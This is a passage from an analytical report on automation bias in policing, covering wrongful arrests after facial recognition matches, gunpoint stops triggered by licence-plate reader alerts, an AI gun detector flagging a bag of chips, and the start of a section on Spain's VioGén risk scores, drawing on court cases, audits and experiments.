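Hospitals can also change who receives the alerts. In the Sepsis Watch programme, described by Nguyen and colleagues, a nurse from the rapid response team reviews the model's output and decides when to involve the treating clinicians. Patients received antibiotics sooner after hospitals adopted this approach, but the nurse's review may not have been the cause.

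## Facial recognition: how a computer's suggestion becomes an arrest

A detective who doubts a facial recognition result can compare the two pictures again or show one to a witness, but both checks rely on the same resemblance that led the software to suggest that person. Police can therefore mistake either check for independent confirmation. A nurse who doubts a sepsis alert, by contrast, can examine the patient.

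### From a camera image to a warrant

A typical American case goes through five steps:

1. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, often a still from a security camera.
2. The software compares it with a gallery of known faces, such as police mugshots, and returns a candidate list, which means the faces most similar to the picture. Each face may come with a similarity score.
3. An examiner or detective looks through the list and chooses one person, or nobody.
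4. Police often put that person's photo in a line-up with photos of other people, called fillers, and ask a witness to pick out the culprit.
5. A detective asks a judge for an arrest warrant.

British police begin in much the same way. *Police use of facial recognition*, a UK government guide, describes how investigators send images to a colleague trained to use the software, which compares them with custody photos in the Police National Database.

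A score of 93% is easy to misread as a 93% chance of guilt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that the score measures how similar the software's numerical descriptions of two faces are, and that a stated confidence level may not match the true probability that the faces belong to the same person.

A larger gallery also produces more false matches. Suppose a gallery holds 250,000 people, and pictures of two different people reach a certain score once in every 10,000 comparisons. A search would then find about 25 people who reach that score but are not the culprit. If the culprit is in the gallery and also reaches the score, each of the 26 has about a 4% chance of being the right person, going by the score alone. If the culprit is not in the gallery, all 25 are innocent.

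### Why a line-up does not check the software

A line-up works best when police suspect someone for reasons other than his appearance. If detectives suspect an innocent man because his car was near the scene, he probably looks no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up do, so a witness has little reason to pick him. An innocent man selected by software because he resembles the culprit is at much greater risk of being picked. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells, who studies eyewitness errors, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025).

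An invented example illustrates the difference. Before the line-up, the suspect has a one-in-four chance of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 3. A witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

| | Ordinary suspect | Lookalike chosen by software |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness picks the suspect if innocent | 10% | 50% |
| How much a pick multiplies the odds of guilt | 6 times | 1.2 times |
| Chance of guilt after one witness picks the suspect | 67% | 29% |

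Even if a second witness picks the lookalike independently, the chance of guilt rises only to about 32%.

The arrest of Trevis Williams in New York in April 2025 shows how police can trust a line-up over better evidence. A woman had told police that a delivery man exposed himself to her, and she described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. According to Atlanta Black Star (2025), she later picked Williams from six photos. *Man's wrongful arrest puts NYPD's use of facial recognition tech under scrutiny* (Cranmore, 2025) reports that Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police were looking for. Police acted on her choice from the line-up, even though it depended on the software and conflicted with the description she had given independently. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed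 line-ups of this kind.

Police are also not always told that a suspect's name came from facial recognition. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank's investigator sent a picture of a woman suspected of fraud in Maryland to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a facial recognition search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The bank told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two other counties only that the woman was "recognized" as a suspect in the first county's investigation. All three police forces then sought Williams based on that one search and their own impression that the pictures looked alike. She spent six months in jail, though she had never been to Maryland.

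### Robert Williams in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from an expensive shop. The surveillance image was the first warning. The Federation of American Scientists prints it beside the photo of Williams and notes that people struggle to tell whether the two show the same man.

The second warning was the length of the candidate list. Michigan's software returned hundreds of possible matches, according to the Post, and Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state, picked Williams from among them. In a 2023 deposition, she explained that she had "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips and cheeks. But the software had compiled the list by similarity, so even the innocent people on it would share features with the culprit. That made shared features weak evidence, and a clear difference would have been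 more informative.

The line-up added almost no evidence against Williams. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the woman who picked him out worked for a security firm and had seen only the video, not the theft itself. Her choice was therefore another comparison between the same image and the same face. The newspaper also reported that Williams had an alibi, which police would have found if they had checked for one.

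### Robert Dillon in Florida

A more recent case has a fuller record of what police could have checked. Just before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police eventually arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. He sued in June 2026. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* report his lawyers' account of the investigation.

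| Step | What police had | What they could have used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | An officer's phone photos of a screen showing the security footage | The original footage, and footage of earlier visits, since the manager recognized the man as a regular customer |
| Candidate list | Dillon's name, with a score of 93% | His home at the other end of the state |
| Detective's review | A database search for Dillon's vehicles | The result of that search: no licence plate camera had recorded them in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the crime |
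| Line-up | Two witnesses who picked Dillon | Records of the food order the man was collecting, which probably included a name and payment details |
| Warrant | An application that left out evidence in Dillon's favour | Phone location data, or proof that he was at work that day |

The two identifications were weaker evidence than they look because both witnesses were choosing from photos that included a lookalike. Police have nevertheless pointed to them in their defence, according to Biometric Update. The licence plate search was also limited evidence, since cameras do not cover every road and Dillon could have travelled in someone else's car. Still, it was one of the few checks that did not depend on his face, and it gave the detective a reason to look further. The order records would have been better because they could have led to the actual culprit.

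Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, nine months after the crime. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, when his lawyer showed that he had been at work. The allegations about the investigation come from one side of a lawsuit, and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran the search, declined to comment on it.

### Alvi Choudhury in England

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that Choudhury had never visited the city. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for almost ten hours. His photo was in the national database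 only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. His solicitor, Gould (2026), adds in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the photo was more than four years old and that Choudhury had no convictions.

Thames Valley Police apologized for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. The force said officers had made their own visual assessment after the software found a match. Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage was clean-shaven and looked about 18. He also said the officers who came to interview him told him that, after comparing the footage with his picture, they knew he was not the suspect. The first officers may have been more inclined to see a likeness because the software had already found a match, although the later officers had the advantage of meeting him.

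The software was also more likely to produce a false match for someone like Choudhury. Research for the Home Office found false positive rates of 4.0% for Asian faces, 5.5% for black faces and 0.04% for white faces at certain settings. This disparity affects which innocent people the software suggests, but it does not explain why an officer would accept the suggestion despite a visible difference in age.

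### Experiments on judging the candidates

Choosing from a candidate list is hard even for people who do it for a living. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists generated by a system that screens passport applications for fraud. In the first experiment, participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces and more than 60% of those for children. In the second, passport officers who used the system daily at work performed as well as students, while specially trained facial examiners did better than both groups by 20 percentage points.

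The software makes the task difficult by filling the list with lookalikes. White and colleagues did not measure how much people trusted the software, so these errors are not necessarily automation bias. But their results show that an officer's own comparison of the pictures is a poor safeguard, and that experience without specialized training may not improve it. Robert Williams's case shows that training does not remove the risk either.

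Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that pairs of photos showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a decision, "same" or "different", supposedly from a computer or another person. Others saw no decision. The decisions shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, regardless of the stated source. Gaube and colleagues had similar results when they changed the stated source of advice about chest X-rays.

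The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers needed before calling two faces the same, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. This is closer to anchoring than to the failure to check that Mosier and Skitka described, so telling an officer to look carefully may not be enough. An officer can study both pictures closely and still accept a likeness that would have seemed too weak without the word "match".

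An experiment published in 2025 tested how the details shown with a candidate affect the comparison of faces. The 149 participants acted as examiners, comparing a picture of a culprit with three candidates. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. In another, they randomly added biographical details, such as a record of similar crimes or military service abroad at the time of the crime. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score or the incriminating history looked most like the culprit. The participants were not police examiners, but the random assignment shows that the added details caused the difference.

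Better evidence about professionals comes from a 2012 study of fingerprint examiners, cited by the Post. Dror and colleagues slipped 3,680 computer-generated lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the correct print. The examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print at the top of a list, and they made these errors even when the correct print was further down the same list. A detective who sees Dillon's name with a score of 93% may be swayed by both the ranking and the score.

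### How often police rely on a match alone

The Post's reporters identified 75 US police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 had too little detail to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments, across 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

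The 65% is a share of departments, not of arrests. Departments that keep detailed records and release them may also differ from the rest. Not all of the people arrested were innocent, since one of the four people in such arrests in Florence, Kentucky, pleaded guilty. The figures are evidence that the practice is widespread, but they do not give an error rate.

The latest published count of people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match is at least 15. The ACLU gave that figure in June 2026, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Other counts are lower:

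- The Post counted eight in January 2025. One was Jason Vernau, whom the software had matched correctly to a picture from a Miami bank. The bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer, and they never checked the time of the transaction.
- The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026.
- Yu and Wessler later listed 14. They left out Vernau, presumably because the software had made no error.

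The counts of nine and 14 differ because of which cases had become public and which ones each organization knew about or chose to include. The dates of the arrests do not explain the gap, since all 14 had taken place by August 2025. More cases are likely to emerge. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested in 2024, is not on Yu and Wessler's list and would apparently be the sixteenth.

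The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown. Police and prosecutors rarely tell the public when they have used facial recognition, and the Post found that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring them to disclose it. A defendant who never learns about the search cannot challenge it. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The known wrongful arrests are few compared with that total, but nobody has checked how many of the other arrests were mistakes.

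### The defence: a lead, not an identification

Police and vendors answer that the software only provides leads. New York police told reporters that facial recognition is never the sole basis for an arrest, according to Hoodline (2025). Under the Orlando police policy, which Right on Crime quotes, a result is neither a positive identification nor probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. In another case, software led police to Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom they wrongly suspected of bank fraud in North Dakota. Its maker stated that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required", according to Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* concludes that police usually make the mistake, not the software.

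Much of this is true. In the case of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Vernau's arrest involved no software error. Facial recognition can also work well as a lead. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used it alongside phone location data and social media posts.

The claim that a match is never the only basis for an arrest is harder to accept. After Jacksonville police wrongly arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, the sheriff's office said it was incorrect to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor. The only other investigative step Reason magazine could identify was a line-up shown to the witness and his brother. If a line-up counts as corroboration, the police statement is accurate, but requiring more than a match offers little protection. In its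 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed to stop officers from seeking warrants based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up.

A written policy also has little effect on officers who do not know it. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes a review published by British inspectors in November 2026, which found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Experienced investigators generally understood this. The inspectors also found a few cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology. An accompanying Home Office survey covered 779 users of the national database. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, about a third were wrong or unsure whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification,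 and nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users responded, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Courts have begun to test the defence as well. Osorio alleges in his complaint that the Florence department's policy treated facial recognition only as a source of leads, but that a detective relied on nothing else. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling does not decide whether he is liable.

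Vendors also cannot show that the software is rarely at fault in police work. It performs almost perfectly on clear photos in laboratory tests, but Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody had independently tested it the way police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

Parks's and Dillon's cases fit the definition of automation bias, since police had evidence against the match or could easily have obtained it. But eagerness to solve a case, rather than trust in the software, may also lead police to accept a match. In St. Louis, detectives had spent months looking for the men who beat a security guard when a search suggested Christopher Gatlin. They showed a line-up to the victim, who had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing, and steered him from another man's photo to Gatlin's. The judge who threw out the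 identification thought the detective had been overzealous in trying to solve the case. Detectives that eager for a suspect might have treated an anonymous tip the same way.

A tip usually names someone with some connection to the place or the people involved, while a search through millions of faces can return someone with none. Lipps lived about 1,200 miles from the banks in North Dakota, and the distance alone was a reason to ask where she had been before sending anyone to arrest her.

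## Automated alerts and armed police stops

A mistaken licence plate alert can lead to an armed stop within minutes, while police may have months to check a mistaken facial recognition match before it leads to an arrest. Automated licence plate readers are cameras, on poles or in police cars, that photograph passing vehicles. Software reads each plate and compares it with a hot list of plates linked to stolen cars, other crimes or missing people. If a plate matches, police receive an alert.

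### From an alert to drawn guns

In an ordinary traffic stop, an officer walks up to the window and asks for the driver's licence. A stolen-car alert often leads instead to what police call a high-risk stop. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), an audit of the city's licence-plate readers, describes the procedure. Officers call for backup, a supervisor and a helicopter. They take cover behind their cars, draw their guns and order everyone out of the stopped car.

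The audit covered August and September 2025, when alerts led to 68 stops that ended in arrests. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of them (68%). The audit has no matching figure for stops of innocent drivers.

Police use these tactics because someone in a stolen car may be armed, but they also remove the easiest chance to discover a mistake. In an ordinary stop, the driver can hand over the car's papers and explain, whereas officers in a high-risk stop may handcuff people before looking at the papers. A driver who hesitates or reaches for a phone during a high-risk stop may also seem dangerous.

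### An experiment on expecting a gun

Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how information that officers receive on the way to a call affects their decision to shoot. His university summarized the results in *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), and Force Science News' *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the set-up. About 300 serving officers from 18 American police agencies took turns holding a laser pistol in front of a large screen. Each heard a dispatcher report a possible trespasser peering into the windows of a house.

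Taylor randomly chose some officers to hear an update. Half of them heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, and the other half heard that he appeared to be talking on a mobile phone. The screen then showed a man with his hands in his jacket pocket. In one version of the video he quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it at the officer, and in the other he pulled out a gun.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
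|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% |
| He appeared to be talking on a phone | 6% |

Every officer who saw the man draw a gun shot him, whatever the dispatcher had said. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 50 officers, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this large. Taylor attributes them to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and overlook the rest.

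The false information came from a human dispatcher, so the experiment did not measure automation bias. The officers had no way to check the information, because the man's hand was in his pocket and they had only a moment to react. The results suggest that a wrong alert could cause harm even after officers arrive and look for themselves, by changing what they think they see. A stolen-car alert contains no information about a gun, so its effect may be weaker.

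Accurate information, by contrast, made officers much less likely to shoot by mistake. Withholding alerts from officers would therefore also remove this benefit. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time to assess the situation, where possible.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

As in screening for a rare disease, most alerts for wanted cars can be false even if the software seldom makes a mistake. Suppose cameras read a million plates, 400 of them on wanted cars, and the software recognizes all 400. It also misreads one in a thousand of the other 999,600 plates as one on the hot list. Police then get about 1,000 false alerts and 400 correct ones, so the alert precision is 400 ÷ 1,400, or about 29%.

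Better software would help, but so would a person who looks at the plate:

| Plates misread as a listed plate | Check before the stop | False alerts left | Correct alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1,000 | 400 | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Catches 95% of misreads | 50 | 400 | 89% |

The Roseville Police Department in California found that 1,011 (71%) of its 1,427 alerts for stolen cars or cars linked to serious crimes were misreads. The other 416 (29%) were correct matches, the same precision as in the first row of the table. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

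The department credits its verification rule. A dispatcher first compares the camera's picture with the listed plate, then asks the agency that listed it whether police still want the car. Officers who find the car must read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department confirms that a criminal violation is still active. This rule is local policy, although some states require a plate check by law.

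Roseville's figures are self-reported, but they are good evidence that a department can use a very inaccurate system without stopping innocent drivers. The inaccuracy may even have helped, because officers who know that seven in ten alerts are wrong have an obvious reason to check them. A more accurate system might make officers less careful.

The workload was also small. Roseville had about two alerts a day over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). In Los Angeles, cameras inside police cars produced 50,183 alerts in two months, or more than 800 a day. Many were duplicates, so the alerts involved only 5,911 different plates. Officers recorded no action on 4,575 of those plates. A department that checks a plate only when an officer is about to stop the car would have far fewer checks to make.

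The Institute for Justice, a law firm suing two cities over their plate readers, makes a much larger estimate of errors, at well over a billion wrong readings a month. It bases this on figures from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier, which says its cameras accurately capture 93% of passing plates and make more than 20 billion readings a month. Most misreads will not cause a false alert, because the wrong number would have to be on a hot list. The 93% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts are false.

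### Correct readings of outdated lists

A camera can read a plate correctly and still lead police to an innocent driver, because the hot list may be wrong. In the two months of the Los Angeles audit, officers confirmed 161 alerts as accurate plate matches but later learned that the cars were not stolen. The inspector general warned that records sometimes stay on a hot list after the owner has recovered the car.

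Over the same period, alerts led police to 337 stolen cars. That suggests about one alert on a car that was not stolen for every two stolen cars found, but the ratio is rough. Officers could record only one outcome for each alert, and several officers sometimes recorded different outcomes for the same incident. The audit also left out the results of alerts from roof-mounted cameras.

CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* and 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* described the 161 alerts as stops, but the audit does not establish that police stopped all 161 cars, since an officer can sometimes learn over the radio that a listing is out of date. The alerts also came from cameras made by Axon, another supplier, not from Flock's.

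When a listing is outdated, an officer can't catch the error by looking carefully at the plate, because the plate does match. Checking the database behind the hot list can only repeat the error, as the barcode scan did in the San Francisco overdose. Asking the agency that reported the theft is more useful, though its records may also be out of date. An officer who asks and gets a wrong answer has not shown automation bias, because the agency was a reasonable source to trust. Failing to ask when it was possible is closer to automation bias.

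The Los Angeles Police Department said in its response to the audit, quoted by 404 Media, that such errors generally result from delays outside its control, such as when another police force or a car's owner is slow to clear a plate. This is plausible, since only the agency that adds a car to the state's database can remove it. Automatic expiry would limit the damage. Plates that Los Angeles officers add by hand to their own list expire after three days, but entries in the state database and the county sheriff's list have no such limit.

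In August 2026, officers in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell twice in one week with guns drawn because an alert linked her car to a homicide. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports that a Milwaukee police employee should have deleted the alert days earlier. The second stop is especially hard to excuse because the first gave police a chance to discover the error and delete the alert.

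A listing can also be wrong from the start. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, surrounded Joel Feder, a car reviewer who was test-driving a Range Rover. The car's plate was "34 10 DTM", with the "10" in smaller characters. According to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop*, someone in California had reported a stolen plate and entered it in the national database as "34 DTM". The Institute for Justice lists the case as a misread, but according to the police chief, the error was in the database.

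### Toledo and Sherwood

In Toledo, Ohio, in April 2024, a Flock camera misread a 7 as a 2 on Brandon Upchurch's license plate. The resulting alert was for a stolen tan Chevrolet Malibu, but Upchurch was driving a red Dodge pickup. Officer Adrian Wilson pulled him over, pointed a gun at him and told him to throw out his keys.

Atlanta Black Star's *‘Get the… Off Me!’* quotes Upchurch's lawsuit, which says that department rules required Wilson to compare the plate with the alert and that he did not. Wilson then radioed for backup and read out the real plate number. The lawsuit says he now knew that the plates did not match but carried on because Upchurch's behaviour made him think there was "something more to the situation".

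More officers arrived and ordered Upchurch to the ground. According to Atlanta Black Star, he was about to kneel, but a local television station reported that he refused. Wilson released a police dog, which bit Upchurch, and he spent several hours in jail. The charges against him were dismissed, and he later agreed to a settlement.

The first part of the stop is a clear case of automation bias, because the alert was wrong and Wilson drew his gun without checking the number on the back of the truck, which contradicted it. His decision to continue the stop is different, because by then he had read the correct number. If the lawsuit is right, he relied on his own interpretation of Upchurch's behaviour, although believing that he had stopped a car thief may have influenced it.

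Toledo's police department also judged the two decisions separately. WTOL's *Toledo police say investigation into K-9 use during traffic stop* reports that an internal investigation found the use of the dog lawful and within policy, but the department reprimanded Wilson for failing to verify the plate. The police chief said that "a different course of action might have produced a more favorable outcome".

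In Sherwood, Arkansas, in February 2026, a camera flagged a black Chevrolet Tahoe as carrying the stolen plate APX55Y, but the Tahoe's plate was APX55X. According to Carscoops' *Arkansas Police Drew Guns On A Family*, Officer Seth Kinkade wrote in his report that he checked the camera's picture and read the plate as APX55Y. He later blamed a broken plate frame for the misreading.

Kinkade ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed him. A second officer did the same to the driver's partner, while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. A dispatcher reported only afterward that the plate was not listed as stolen. Kinkade radioed back, "Are you sure?", according to Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate*.

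If Kinkade's report is accurate, he did check the evidence but saw what the software had reported, much as volunteers in the face-matching experiment saw more resemblance after reading the word "same". An X and a Y are also easy to confuse in a poor picture. But he drew his gun before he had an answer from the dispatcher, whose check found the error. Waiting for that answer would probably have prevented the armed stop.

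The Sherwood Police Department (2026) replied that the officer had only recently finished training and had since received more. It knew of no earlier traffic stop based only on Flock information. The department was still completing its written policy on the cameras more than three years after installing the first one.

A misread plate is also harder to catch when the car appears to match the alert. In February 2024, a deputy in York County, South Carolina, pointed his gun at Steven Melvin after an alert for a stolen dark-coloured BMW. Melvin was driving a black BMW, and the camera had misread only the first letter of his plate, according to WFAE's *York County man held at gunpoint after Flock camera mistake, lawsuit says* (2026). The sheriff's office blamed an illegal tinted plate cover. That may explain the camera's error, but a hard-to-read plate is also a reason to confirm the number before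 drawing a gun.

| Stop | What was wrong with the alert | What happened to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Toledo, 2024 | Misread plate | Skipped before the officer drew his gun |
| York County, 2024 | Misread plate | Identified the error only after the deputy had detained the driver |
| Sherwood, 2026 | Misread plate | The officer misread the picture, and the dispatcher's answer came too late |
| Plymouth, 2026 | Incomplete database entry | Uncovered the entry error only after the stop |
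| Brookfield, Wisconsin, 2026 | Outdated alert | Staff failed to clear the alert |

### How common wrongful stops are

The Institute for Justice searched news reports and court records and found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed license plate readers harmed innocent people. In nearly two-thirds, officers pointed guns before they realized the mistake. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In the others, people had entered the wrong information or misunderstood what the system showed.

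These proportions may not hold for wrongful stops in general. A gunpoint stop is more likely to reach a newspaper or a court than a brief, polite one, so the true share with drawn guns is probably lower. The true number of cases is probably much higher. The institute's list has since grown to 37 entries, though one is Roseville's misread figure rather than a stop.

The list also includes mistakes that did not begin with an alert. In San Diego, officers looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking searched Flock's records by the car's appearance. They found a different red Alfa Romeo, five miles from the crime, and arrested its occupants. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail. As in the facial recognition arrests, a search by appearance led police to the wrong target.

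Oak Park, Illinois, is the only place the institute found that regularly publishes figures on such errors. In a typical reporting period, a third or more of the stops police made there after Flock alerts ended with the driver released because of data problems. Flock told CBS News that situations like Feder's are rare. They are rare compared with billions of plate readings, but Oak Park's figure, which covers only stops that followed alerts, is a better guide to how far an officer can trust an alert when deciding whether to pull someone over.

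### What police and Flock say

Police say that plate readers catch criminals. In KESQ's *LA police commission OKs suspension of Flock cameras amid contract talks* (2026), Los Angeles police commander Randy Goddard calls the technology "a proven public safety tool". His department can point to 337 recovered cars and 74 arrests in two months, and Sherwood police credit their cameras with helping in 23 arrests in about three and a half years. Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards* quotes a police chief who calls Flock the biggest crime-fighting tool of his career.

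The recoveries and arrests are real benefits, but the totals do not show how many of the cars police would have found without the alerts. These benefits also do not justify skipping the check, because officers can still recover a stolen car after reading its plate. Under Roseville's rule, police could still use alerts to find wanted cars. The main drawback of checking is delay, which could occasionally let a thief escape.

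Flock told CBS News that police should not stop a car because of an alert alone. In August 2026 the company announced new safeguards, including audits of unusual searches, a case number for every search and a shorter standard period for storing data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amid public backlash, surveillance tech company Flock announces platform changes* (2026). These measures address officers who misuse the records, for example to track someone they know, rather than officers who act on a false alert in good faith.

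### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of Doritos. The school system uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in images from about 7,000 cameras. The software flagged the bag as a possible gun. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, agreed and sent the alert to school and police staff.

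The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub* gives the school system's timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sent the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- 7:17: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- 7:23: Police arrived, after a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

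Officers, many with their guns drawn, ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The four students sued in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to their complaint, the system had sent an automatic cancellation notice to everyone who received the alert. The principal later opened the original alert, took a screenshot of Allen and sent it to the school's officer.

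The safety staff showed appropriate reliance when they looked at the picture, recognized a bag of chips and rejected the alert within two minutes. Omnilert's reviewers also checked the image but mistook the bag for a gun, and the software's warning may have made them more likely to do so. The company says the lighting and the way Allen held the bag made it look like a gun. Allen, who saw the picture, says it looked like a bag of chips.

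The principal's role is the hardest to classify. If she saw the image and accepted the word "gun" without judging the image herself, or without asking the security office, that was automation bias. She may instead have thought the object really looked like a gun, or felt that she had to report any possible weapon. The Baltimore Banner quoted a school spokesperson who first said that the principal had followed protocol and did not know about the cancellation, but later said that administrators were expected to contact the security office directly. If the principal did not know, poor communication is a better explanation than trust in the software.

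The police who came had received a report from people, not just an alert from a machine. The report described a possible gun in an image as "a suspicious person with a weapon" and omitted that three officials had already rejected the alert. Similarly, a bank told police that Kimberlee Williams had been "recognized" but did not mention facial recognition. Officers who believe such a report are relying on colleagues, and Taylor's experiment suggests how dangerous a false report of a gun can be once they arrive.

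The lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If so, they made the same kind of mistake as the Toledo officer. County police had earlier said that officers responded appropriately to the information they had. The department declined to comment on the lawsuit, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

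The system's record made human review essential. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that Maryland's education inspector general found 99% of gun alerts in the county's schools were false. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun would be the worst outcome. That design is sensible if the reviewers' decision is final, but at Kenwood the people who received the original alert could still act on it after the reviewers had cancelled it.

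The school system and Omnilert initially defended the technology. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that the superintendent at the time said the program had worked as intended by raising an alert for people to examine. Omnilert later apologized to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". In nearby Charles County, which uses the same software, alerts go only to the security team, so a principal cannot act on one before the team has reviewed it. The district's safety director told the Banner that it had not had any false positives.

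### Fireworks in Chicago

In January 2024 a Chicago police officer responded to an alert from a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. The officer heard a bang from fireworks and fired at a boy.

An alert about gunfire is a reason to investigate, so going to the scene was not automation bias. An officer who goes there to look and listen is gathering evidence independent of the system. Even if the alert was false, the officer could respond to it without believing that someone had fired a gun.

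The decision to shoot is harder to classify. The officer reacted to a sound he had heard himself, so he did not simply rely on the computer's output instead of his own observation. But the alert had warned him to expect gunfire, which may have made a firework sound like a shot. Taylor tested the same mechanism, but with a human dispatcher rather than a microphone system. The alert is therefore a possible cause of the shooting, although the shooting is not clearly a case of automation bias.

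Nobody can know whether the officer would have fired without the alert. In Taylor's experiment, 28% of the officers who had heard nothing about a gun still shot the man with the phone.

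## Risk scores: which recommendations officials override

An officer can check a licence-plate alert by looking at the plate, but officials cannot check a risk score this way because it predicts an event that has not happened yet. Even an attack that follows a low score does not prove the score was wrong, since low risk does not mean no risk. Officials can still notice facts that a score has missed, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from a Spanish police system and an American child-welfare hotline.

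### How VioGén sets a woman's protection

Spain's Interior Ministry introduced VioGén in 2007 to estimate whether a woman who has suffered violence from a current or former partner will suffer it again. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organization Eticas, describes the version then in use. An officer fills in a form with 35 indicators, including weapons, death threats, extreme jealousy and whether the woman has said she wants to leave. The software weights the indicators, adds them up and converts the total into one of five risk levels.

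The risk level largely determines what the police do next. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the protection police provide, and Eticas gives the share of active cases at each level.

| Level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.3% | Mainly follow-up calls |
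| Low | 41.8% | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium and high | 12.9% | More support, such as patrols and monitoring of the abuser |
| Extreme | 0.02% | 24-hour surveillance |

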